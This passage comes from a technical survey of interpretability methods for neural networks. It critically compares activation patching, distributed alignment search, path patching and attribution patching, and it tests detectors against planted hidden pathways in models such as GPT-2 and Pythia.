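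Grant and colleagues then move the patched state to the nearest point between the two class A examples. The decision no longer flips, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But that point is the midpoint of the two examples, and the network gives it a sum of 0, so it is not a class A state. This projection can therefore also remove effects that a real class A state would have.

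A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the first patched example switches to a third class when a separate context value exceeds 0.75. Natural examples switch only above 1.25, based on the network's weights. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss the change.

Whether a divergence between patched and natural states is harmful depends on the claim. A patch that works through an unnatural route can still control the output, but the unnatural route undermines the claim that the model normally works that way.

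### Learning which direction to patch

Models often spread a piece of information across many neurons, so swapping one neuron may transfer little of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which direction in activation space to swap. For a direction $v$ of length 1, a source activation $h_s$ and a target activation $h_t$, the patched activation is

$$\hat h = h_t + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_t)\,v$$

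This patch replaces the target's value along $v$ and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ until patched runs give the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new patched runs that give the predicted answer. DAS can also learn several directions at once.

The training signal depends only on the answer, so nothing in it favours the model's normal route. Grant and colleagues add a term that keeps the patched activation close to a natural reference:

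$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12 \|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The reference $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average of natural activations in which each variable has the value it should have after the patch. On a 7-billion-parameter model, small weights on the term that uses this reference reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the term applied only to the relevant directions cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Across learned directions tested on classes left out of training, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

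The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, which the researchers had to generate for the larger model. It also penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they say hidden pathways could remain even when total divergence is reduced.

### The dispute over misleading directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how DAS could find a misleading direction. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0, so the output depends on $x$ only through the third.

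Patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5, even though it leaves the third value unchanged. The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second value, which changes the output.

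An MLP layer can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that carries the order of the two names to the name movers in the IOI task. They trained DAS at the last token of layer 8, once on the MLP's neurons and once on the residual stream. In the table, a fall of 100% means the two names became equally likely, and a negative fall means the model became more confident in the right name.

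| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the null-space part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual stream direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the MLP direction as misleading and the residual stream direction as faithful, so they are not objecting to DAS in general.

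In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how a network distributes information, since there is no reason to expect natural variation in activations to avoid the null space. They also question whether the experiments show the problem in real models. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. For a second task, factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so many directions could pass the test without capturing anything general.

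The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the IOI test, which used new names and sentence templates. The low flip rate is weaker evidence because several components contribute to the answer in this task, and a patch that removes nearly half of a gap of about 3.5 logits has a large effect even if it seldom changes the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test rejects good directions. In the toy network, they remove the null-space part from the direction of the third hidden value, which both sides consider correct. The patched output then reaches 1.8 instead of 5. However, removing that part shortens the direction from 1 to 0.45, and the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Restoring the length, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make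 the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction would also pass the rescaled test, because only one direction in the toy network affects its single output. Results from the toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a layer with hundreds of directions that affect the output.

One could also defend the MLP direction by arguing that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the mathematics allows this description, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Their best evidence is a control in which they replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, which can't contain a useful signal learned in training, and still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

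### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

In the table above, the DAS direction has a larger effect than the whole state in both places. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours such directions.

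They tested this just before the final output, where patching the whole state reproduces the total effect exactly. For movie reviews in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, patching along a learned direction produced 2.98 times the total effect. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the total effect instead.

In six small models, they found 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where patching the whole state had no clear positive effect. Patching only the direction learned by DAS did have a clear positive effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, but one example reached 49%. Unexplained effects of learned directions are therefore common in these models, but large ones are much rarer.

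The comparison measures only the size of an effect. It doesn't distinguish the faithful residual stream direction from the misleading MLP direction, because patching either one has a larger effect than patching the whole state. It also would not flag the misleading direction in the toy network, where patching the direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

### Planting hidden pathways

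Researchers usually can't tell whether a successful patch worked through the model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, mainly on subject-verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

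Each planted unit computes $\max(0, u^\top x - b)$, where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set the threshold $b$ just above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, but a patch can switch it on. They planted 24 units at a time, in four designs:

- new units that write directly to the output
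- units that drive one existing neuron
- units that drive 64 existing neurons
- units that drive 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range, so that only the combination of values is abnormal

A successful patch counts as "wrong-mechanism" if switching off the planted units reverses the decision. Liu and Chen then checked which measurements could identify these patches among all the successful ones.

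Three of the measurements compare the patched activation with natural activations, without measuring any effect on the output. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest natural activation. Local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average activation, adjusted for how much natural activations vary in each direction. A fourth measurement, proposed by Grant and colleagues, takes the part of the patched activation that lies off the local surface, adds it to natural activations and records the largest change in the output.

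Liu and Chen's own test looks further downstream. It has four steps.

1. Record the normal range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, using natural prompts that lead to the same answer.
2. Run the patched model again, forcing each neuron back into its range, one layer after another.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears.
4. Divide the loss by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

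If the patched logit difference is 5, it falls to 1 after clamping, and the typical value is 4, the score is 1.

### How well the measurements work

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC in the VAE study. Here, we pair each wrong-mechanism success with each genuine one, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong-mechanism success scores higher. A perfect measurement has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A nearest-neighbour AUROC of 0.21 means that the genuine success was farther from the natural activations in about 79% of pairs.

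The table shows the lowest and highest average AUROC across the four models and two tasks. "Visible" covers the first three designs, in which individual neurons leave their normal range.

| Measurement | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
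| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Downstream clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the first two distances scored below 0.5 for every model and design. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The scores also depended on the restriction to successful patches. When Liu and Chen included failures and looked for any patch whose decision came mostly from a planted pathway, local-PCA distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84.

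Clamping's high scores are partly built into the test because, for new units that are normally silent, forcing each neuron back into its range nearly repeats the operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen therefore regard the visible designs as a sanity check and the in-range design as the real test. Clamping scored 0.94 on the in-range design for agreement in GPT-2 but only 0.39 for pronouns in Qwen.

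In the two Pythia models, the in-range scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 when each layer's activity was projected onto a surface fitted to similar natural runs before being clamped. With the same projection, Qwen scored 0.85 for agreement but only 0.48 for pronouns, and GPT-2 scored 0.57 for pronouns. No measurement reliably detected an abnormal combination of individually normal values.

Some of the figures are also not stable to two decimal places. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, with the same code and seed, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

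### What DAS finds when a hidden pathway exists

DAS readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, these pathways accounted for more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes in models with visible pathways. On the agreement task, that share of successes was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy is therefore poor evidence about the model's normal mechanism when an easier pathway exists.

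In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a training penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred DAS from the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most and from the direction it had learned in the original model. At least 92% of the remaining successes then still relied mainly on planted pathways.

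These shares don't estimate how often hidden pathways occur naturally, because Liu and Chen put the pathways there. They also deliberately made many of their patches too strong, scaling some average differences up to five times their size.

### Checking unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, which had no planted pathways. They counted successful patches that lost more than one typical logit difference under clamping. For full patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, the share of such patches was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

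They then restricted DAS by excluding its usual direction and the directions of greatest natural variation. In Pythia-6.9B, with one direction of variation excluded, none of 2,232 successes failed the clamping test. For agreement in Qwen, 49 of 154 successes failed it with one direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30% in each case. All of these failures came from the last token at layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. On average, only 6% of the restricted patches in this test succeeded, so the 30% applies to a small group of unusual interventions.

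Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping or respond abnormally to it, which would distort the result.

The low figures elsewhere are also limited as evidence. In models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were visible, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. So a result near zero is good evidence against reliance on individual neurons outside their normal range, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations. The test also ignores attention and earlier tokens, which is a serious gap because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that freezing attention at places where the whole state had no clear effect removed about 75% of the summed DAS effect.

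### What a researcher can check now

The easiest check on a learned direction is to patch the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects, and their OwnEffect library calculates it. If only the learned direction has an effect, that effect is not evidence that the model uses that part of the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz patch the whole state both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, because some effects appear only when both are patched. However, patching a single position still mixes two runs, and patching the whole state can have no effect because real signals within it cancel.

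Repeating the intervention with later attention weights frozen at their unpatched values helps to locate the excess. For the word "cherished" at layer 10 in the Qwen movie-review example, patching the learned direction produced 86% of the total effect, while patching the whole state produced about 10%. Freezing attention removed 89% of the learned direction's effect. Downstream clamping covers the MLP neurons that this check leaves free, so it is worth running both. For a direction inside an MLP, one can also remove the direction's null-space part, rescale it to length 1 and patch again.

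Software can flag unusual activations automatically. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average natural activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The flag would catch the second point because its values have opposite signs, which is unusual for these activations even though each value is typical on its own.

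The library labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This is a rough guide at best, because a patch can have a large genuine effect and also move the activation far in directions that don't affect the model's output. In a synthetic test by Liu and Chen, a Mahalanobis distance cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 99.6% of the harmless null-space ones. Nadaf describes the feature as a partial mitigation.

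Mahalanobis distance also fails to detect impossible states near the average. Suppose natural activations lie only on the edge of the unit circle and average to (0, 0). Copying the first coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (0, 0). No input produces that state, but its Mahalanobis distance is zero, lower than that of any natural activation.

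## Measuring the effect along a single path

An ordinary patch alters everything downstream of a component, so it doesn't show where the component's influence goes next. MLP 10 in GPT-2 small, for example, feeds the attention heads of layer 11, MLP 11 and the final matrix that computes the logits. If patching MLP 10 breaks the greater-than behaviour, MLP 10 may have been raising the right logits directly or supplying input that MLP 11 uses. An ordinary patch can't distinguish these cases, as Hanna and colleagues point out. A patch with no effect is just as ambiguous, because large effects along two routes may cancel.

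### Path-specific effects

A path-specific effect is the effect transmitted along a chosen set of connections. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, describe it as excluding all other connections by fixing the values they carry. Let $g$ be the chosen set, $a$ the clean input and $a'$ the counterfactual input. Then

$$\text{PSE}_g = Y_g(a) - Y(a')$$

where $Y_g(a)$ is the output score when the input is clean but every connection outside $g$ still carries its value from the counterfactual run.

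Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the pure indirect effect is a special case of the path-specific effect, in which $g$ leaves out only the connections that bypass the component. Denoising therefore measures a path-specific effect along every route out of the component, and path patching narrows the measurement to some of those routes.

### The path patching algorithm

Merullo and colleagues describe path patching as four runs of the model. The sender is the component whose influence is being tested, and the receiver is the component it may influence. The steps in the noising version are as follows.

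1. Run the model on the clean input and save all activations.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and save all activations.
3. Run it on the clean input again, with the sender set to its counterfactual value. Hold the other components after the sender at their clean values, and record what the receiver computes from its altered input.
4. Run it on the clean input once more with the sender left alone. Set the receiver to the value recorded in step 3, and let everything after it respond normally.

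The fall in the output score is the effect of the sender through that receiver. If the receiver is the final output, step 3 already gives this effect. Swapping the two inputs throughout gives the denoising version.

The meaning of "direct" depends on which components stay fixed in step 3. Merullo and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, fix only the attention heads and let the MLPs recompute. In their results, the direct effect of one head on another therefore includes any effect that passes through the MLPs between them.

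The receiver can also be just the queries, keys or values of an attention head. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones to determine where to attend, then copies values from there. Merullo and colleagues used these parts as receivers to trace the IOI circuit backwards in GPT-2 Medium. They first patched paths into the queries of the name movers and found three heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.14) that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. They then patched paths into the values of those three heads and found the heads that detect the repetition. A negative name mover, head 19.1, takes its queries from a mostly different group of heads. Ordinary patching might have found many of the same heads, but it would not have shown the order in which they act.

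### MLP 10 in the greater-than task

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Their counterfactual changes the last two digits of the start year to 01, so "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" becomes "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally promotes years after 1732 then promotes years after 1701, many of which are wrong answers to the original prompt.

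Let $m$ and $m'$ be the clean and counterfactual outputs of MLP 10, $r$ the rest of the residual stream at the last token, and $F$ the function that MLP 11 computes. The table omits layer 11's attention heads for simplicity. In the invented scores, MLP 10 contributes 2 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual, and MLP 11 contributes 4 or 1 depending on whether it receives $m$ or $m'$.

| Patch | Final residual stream | Score | Loss |
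|---|---|---|---|
| None | $r + m + F(r + m)$ | 6 | 0 |
| MLP 10 to the output only | $r + m' + F(r + m)$ | 4 | 2 |
| MLP 10 through MLP 11 only | $r + m + F(r + m')$ | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary patch of MLP 10 | $r + m' + F(r + m')$ | 1 | 5 |

The two path losses add up to the ordinary loss because the residual stream is a sum, although the final normalisation makes this only approximate in GPT-2. The losses do not add up this way for probabilities, which Hanna and colleagues use. Their score is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, and it averages 81.7% in the unpatched model.

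Patching the direct path to the output from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs had the largest effect for MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1. Patching paths through MLP 11 then showed that its main inputs came from MLPs 8, 9 and 10. These three MLPs therefore affect the output both directly and through MLP 11.

To find what MLP 10 depends on, they patched each earlier component along two paths together, one from MLP 10 directly to the output and one from MLP 10 through MLP 11. Information about the start year can reach the last token only through attention heads. Path patching showed that it passes through six heads in layers 5 to 8, which feed MLP 8, and through head 9.1, which feeds MLP 9.

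To test the whole circuit, the model was given the counterfactual input everywhere except along the circuit's paths. It scored 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's score. With the counterfactual input along the circuit's paths and the normal input elsewhere, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit does not exactly reproduce the model's behaviour, however. The gap in probability between the years just after and just before the start year was 8 percentage points in the circuit and 6 in the full model.

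### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can test any set of paths by copying each component that feeds more than one other component, working back to the input until every path has its own copy of it. They then give the clean input to some paths and the counterfactual input to the rest.

Their example is a network with two layers and skip connections, which carry a value past a layer unchanged. It computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, so the input $x$ occurs four times, once per path. Suppose $f_0$ copies its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0.

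| Path given the counterfactual | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Input to output | 5 | 1 |
| Input, $f_0$, output | 5 | 1 |
| Input, $f_1$, output | 3 | 3 |
| Input, $f_0$, $f_1$, output | 3 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 6 |

The single-path losses add up to 8, but the total effect is 6. The two paths through $f_1$ interact because $f_1$ squares the sum of what they carry. Measuring paths instead of components therefore doesn't remove interaction effects.

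Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. In this account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find where the current token occurred earlier and copies the token that followed it. The account specifies which paths should matter for the induction head's queries, keys and values.

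They tested these paths in a two-layer model without MLPs, on 100,000 passages of web text. Their score is 100% if giving the counterfactual input to all the supposedly unimportant paths changes nothing, and 0% if it does as much damage as disabling the induction heads. The standard account scored 28.2%. Testing it path by path helped to show that it left out paths through other first-layer heads, paths from several recent tokens, and paths that let one head promote any earlier token likely to recur. Adding these raised the score to 73.5%.

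A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete. If several identical components determine an output by majority vote, any set of paths that includes a majority of them scores 100%.

### The recanting witness

Outside neural networks, some path-specific effects are impossible to measure because a variable, called a recanting witness, lies on both the target path and another path from the treatment to the outcome. Isolating the target path would require this variable to take its treated value along that path and its untreated value along the other.

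In an invented example, a drug may change the level of a hormone, which is either high or low. The hormone sets an enzyme to the same level, and patients fall ill if the two levels differ. Half of all patients have a high hormone level without the drug. In one town, the drug changes nobody's hormone level, and in a second town it reverses everyone's.

Experiments on these variables give identical results in both towns. With or without the drug, half the patients have a high hormone level and everyone is well. If doctors force the enzyme to be high, half the patients fall ill. But the towns differ in the effect along the path from drug to hormone to enzyme to health. Measuring that effect would require the enzyme to respond to the patient's hormone level on the drug, while health responds directly to the hormone level without the drug. Under those conditions, nobody would fall ill in the first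 town and everybody would in the second. An experiment can't create those conditions because each patient has only one of the two hormone levels at a time.

Avin and colleagues proved in general that when there are no hidden variables, the standard causal model identifies a path-specific effect if and only if the path has no recanting witness (*Graphical models for mediation analysis*, 2018). This means that each connection leaving the treatment must carry a single treatment value. The example violates this condition because the connection from drug to hormone would have to carry both "drug" and "no drug". *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that without such a conflict, the path-specific effect matches a real intervention in an expanded graph that represents each connection leaving the treatment separately.

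If the target path runs from layer 10's attention through MLP 10 straight to the output, MLP 10 is a recanting witness because it also feeds MLP 11. But a researcher can compute MLP 10's output for the same prompt with and without the change to layer 10's attention, then send the changed version to the output and the unchanged version to MLP 11. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) calls this an edge intervention because it sets a variable's value separately for each outgoing connection. In a network, this takes a few lines of code, and the resulting effect is exact for that prompt.

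Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite the recanting witness as a reason to doubt that noising isolates a component's contribution. Their doubt is justified, but denoising measures a path-specific effect exactly. The size of that effect still depends on what the other paths carry, as in the table of four paths above. Like other patches, an edited connection can also create a state that no real input would produce, because MLP 11 and the output receive different versions of MLP 10's output.

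### Subtracting one layer's effect from another's

In their 2026 study of VAEs, Roy and colleagues use the name "path-specific activation patching" for a different calculation. They replace the activations of encoder layer $l$ on a target input with those from a source input, let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the mean latent code moves from the target's code $\mu_t$:

$$C_l = \|\mu_{\text{patched}(l)} - \mu_t\|, \qquad D_l = C_l - C_{l+1}$$

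They call $D_l$ the direct contribution of layer $l$. Their encoders have three hidden layers, and their proof sets the score after the last one to zero. The contributions then add up to the effect of patching the first layer:

$$(C_0 - C_1) + (C_1 - C_2) + (C_2 - 0) = C_0$$

This equation holds for any three numbers. If the scores were 7, 2 and 40, the contributions would be 5, −38 and 40, which add up to 7. Roy and colleagues present the equation as an exact decomposition for encoders without skip connections. In other encoders, they expect the sum to miss $C_0$ by an amount that measures the pathways around the layers. But skip connections can't produce a remainder, so the absence of one isn't evidence about the network.

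In a purely sequential encoder, the scores themselves are also known in advance. Each layer depends only on the layer before it, so replacing all of one layer's activations makes every later activation equal to the source's. The result is always the source's code $\mu_s$, and $C_l = \|\mu_s - \mu_t\|$ for every layer. If that distance is 5, the three scores are 5, 5 and 5, and the contributions are 0, 0 and 5. The last layer gets all the credit, and it would get it in an untrained network too. (Elsewhere, the paper sets the last layer's own score to zero, which would move all the credit to the layer before it.)

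Consistent with this argument, the paper reports very flat profiles across layers for every architecture and dataset, and correctly attributes them to the sequential structure. On dSprites, however, some architectures showed a slight upward trend, which must come from how the experiment was run, for example from using different pairs of images for different layers. The paper attributes this trend to stronger nonlinear compression in each layer, but the scores are equal however nonlinear the layers are.

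The differences between architectures also need another interpretation, because the patching effect here is just the distance between the codes of two inputs, which one can measure without patching. It shows how widely the encoder spreads its codes and doesn't involve the decoder. Roy and colleagues treat β-VAE's patching effects, which were the lowest, as independent confirmation of its low CES, but the patching effect and CES under a fixed sweep both depend on the scale of the code.

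The study's mediation ratio has the same problem. The researchers change one group of input features, as they do for modularity, and record the total shift in the code, TE. They then repeat the change with one layer frozen at its original activations and measure the shift that remains, RE:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{TE} - \text{RE}}{\text{TE}}$$

In a sequential encoder, freezing a whole layer blocks the change completely, so RE is 0 and the ratio is 1. The paper reports ratios near 1 for every layer, feature group and dataset, and acknowledges that this structural limitation prevents the ratio from distinguishing between layers.

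No ratio fell outside the range from 0 to 1, which they take as a sign that the encoder behaves almost linearly. This doesn't follow, because a ratio of exactly 1 is inside that range however nonlinear the encoder is. They also suggest that convolutional encoders escape the limitation because of their spatial structure, but a convolutional encoder without skip connections would give the same result if the researcher replaced or froze a whole layer. In either kind of encoder, patching only some of a layer's neurons would be more informative, because the other neurons then form a bypass.

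Skip connections make the scores and ratios informative, but layer differences still don't measure path effects. Suppose the code is a single number, $x + p + q$, where the first layer computes $p = x$ and the second computes $q = 2(x + p)$. The source input is $x = 1$ and the target input is $x = 0$, so their codes are 6 and 0.

| Measurement | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect, $C_l$ | 3 | 4 |
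| Layer difference, $D_l$ | −1 | 4 |
| Direct effect by path patching | 1 | 4 |
| Mediation ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Path patching shows that the first layer adds 1 to the code directly and 2 through the second layer, whereas the layer difference gives the first layer's direct contribution as −1. The mediation ratios now differ between layers, but they add up to more than 1 because the path through both layers counts towards each. These results apply when the researcher patches a layer's own output. If the researcher replaced the whole sum that the skip connection carries, nothing would bypass the patch and all the scores would be the same again.

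### The cost of testing many paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At a single token position in GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through one of a layer's 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 routes per layer and $26^{12}$, or about 95 quadrillion, through the model. Including paths that move between positions makes the count even higher.

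GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so researchers usually work backwards from the output instead of testing every pair. They measure each head's direct effect on the output, keep the important heads as receivers, and then test how earlier heads affect those receivers. This search can miss an earlier head whose only receiver looked unimportant in a previous round. Gradient methods need less computation because they estimate the effects of many connections at once.

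Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the cost by removing attention heads before the search starts. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, uses a pruning algorithm called FLAP, which scores heads by their weights and activations. FLAP often removes heads that respond only to particular patterns, such as induction heads. They therefore add a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between clean and counterfactual activations:

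$$S = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{counterfactual}}\|_2$$

The contrastive version has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a necessary head that behaves almost identically on both inputs, such as one that always attends to the previous token. Accelerated Path Patching keeps every head that either version selects, then runs an automated form of path patching on those heads.

The tests covered five tasks in two GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Pruning removed 56% to 74% of the heads, averaging about 65% across the 20 combinations of task and model. The abstract gives 56% as the average, but that is the lowest value in the results. Accelerated Path Patching needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer arithmetic operations than searching all the heads.

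The table gives averages over the four models. "Restored" is the share of the original logit difference that remains when the heads outside the circuit take their counterfactual values. Recall is the share of the full search's heads that the accelerated search also found, and precision is the share of the accelerated search's heads that the full search also found.

| Task | Restored, full search | Restored, accelerated | Recall | Precision |
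|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 82% | 72% | 66% | 86% |
| Greater-than | 77% | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| Gendered pronouns | 76% | 73% | 52% | 65% |
| Repeating a name (induction) | 82% | 81% | 62% | 69% |
| Completing Python documentation | 56% | 49% | 61% | 83% |

Across all tasks, the accelerated circuits restored 70.4% of the behaviour. The paper reports 76.0% for the full search, though the individual results for that search average 74.6%. The loss is modest, but the two searches often select different heads. Average recall is only 64%, so the accelerated search is a poor choice for finding a complete list of heads.

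The full search can include unnecessary heads, so low recall isn't always a failure. For pronouns in GPT-2 large, the accelerated circuit restored 80% of the behaviour with 23 heads, while the full circuit restored 74% with 73 heads. On IOI in the same model, however, the accelerated circuit restored only 68%, compared with 93% for the full circuit. Pruning had discarded nearly half of the full circuit's heads, and the later search couldn't recover them.

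The method also searches only attention heads, although Andersen and colleagues say it could include MLPs. As tested, it couldn't have found MLPs 8 to 11, the largest direct contributors in the greater-than circuit apart from head 9.1.

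## Gradient estimates and benchmarks for comparing methods

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if the token embeddings and MLPs count as senders and each head's queries, keys and values count as separate receivers. An exact test of one connection takes at least one patched run, so testing them all on 1,000 prompt pairs would take more than 32 million runs. Accelerated Path Patching saves work by discarding heads before the search. Attribution patching keeps every connection and estimates all their effects at once, from two ordinary runs and one backward pass per prompt pair.

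A backward pass, which engineers use to train networks, computes the gradient of the output score with respect to every activation. Each gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that activation changed slightly.

### A straight-line estimate

Let $h$ be a component's activation, $h'$ its replacement, and $S$ the output score as a function of that one activation. With $\delta = h' - h$, Taylor's theorem gives the exact effect of the patch as

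$$S(h') - S(h) = \delta^\top \nabla S(h) + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H\, \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $S$. Attribution patching keeps the first term, the activation change times the gradient, and drops the rest. For a connection from $u$ to $v$, the researcher multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. This version is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

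The estimate is good when the score follows a nearly straight line between $h$ and $h'$. Suppose the score is $S(h) = \tanh(h)$, which flattens as it approaches 1. If the patch lowers the activation from 3 to 0, the score falls from 0.995 to 0. But the slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so the estimated change is −0.030, about 3% of the true change, and a researcher estimating noising effects would discard this component. If the patch raises the activation from 0 to 3, the slope at the starting point is 1 and the estimated change is 3, so a researcher estimating denoising effects would overrate the component threefold, since the true change is 0.995.

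Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature that causes such errors is mostly in the network after the patched component. Along the direction of a patch, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So inspecting a neuron's own activation function reveals little about whether its estimate is reliable.

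They also measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. This error ranged from 7% for the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for factual recall in Pythia-410M. On the IOI task in GPT-2, head 4.11, which helps detect the repeated name, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

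### Attempts to repair the estimate

Integrated gradients replace the single slope with an average of slopes at several points between the two activations. If the method varies only one component's activation at a time, the result approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. But each component then needs its own series of backward passes, and Zhang and Wang put the compute at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

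EAP-IG is a form that needs less compute, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. One common variant moves the whole input gradually from counterfactual to clean and collects the gradients of all components at each step. This handles saturation, but it no longer measures the effect of patching one component. In the AND network described earlier, with the AND written as a product, denoising gives 0, noising gives 1 and this variant gives 0.5. It also gives 0.5 in the OR network, where denoising gives 1 and noising gives 0. In both cases it splits the interaction evenly between the component and its bypass, and using more steps wouldn't change that.

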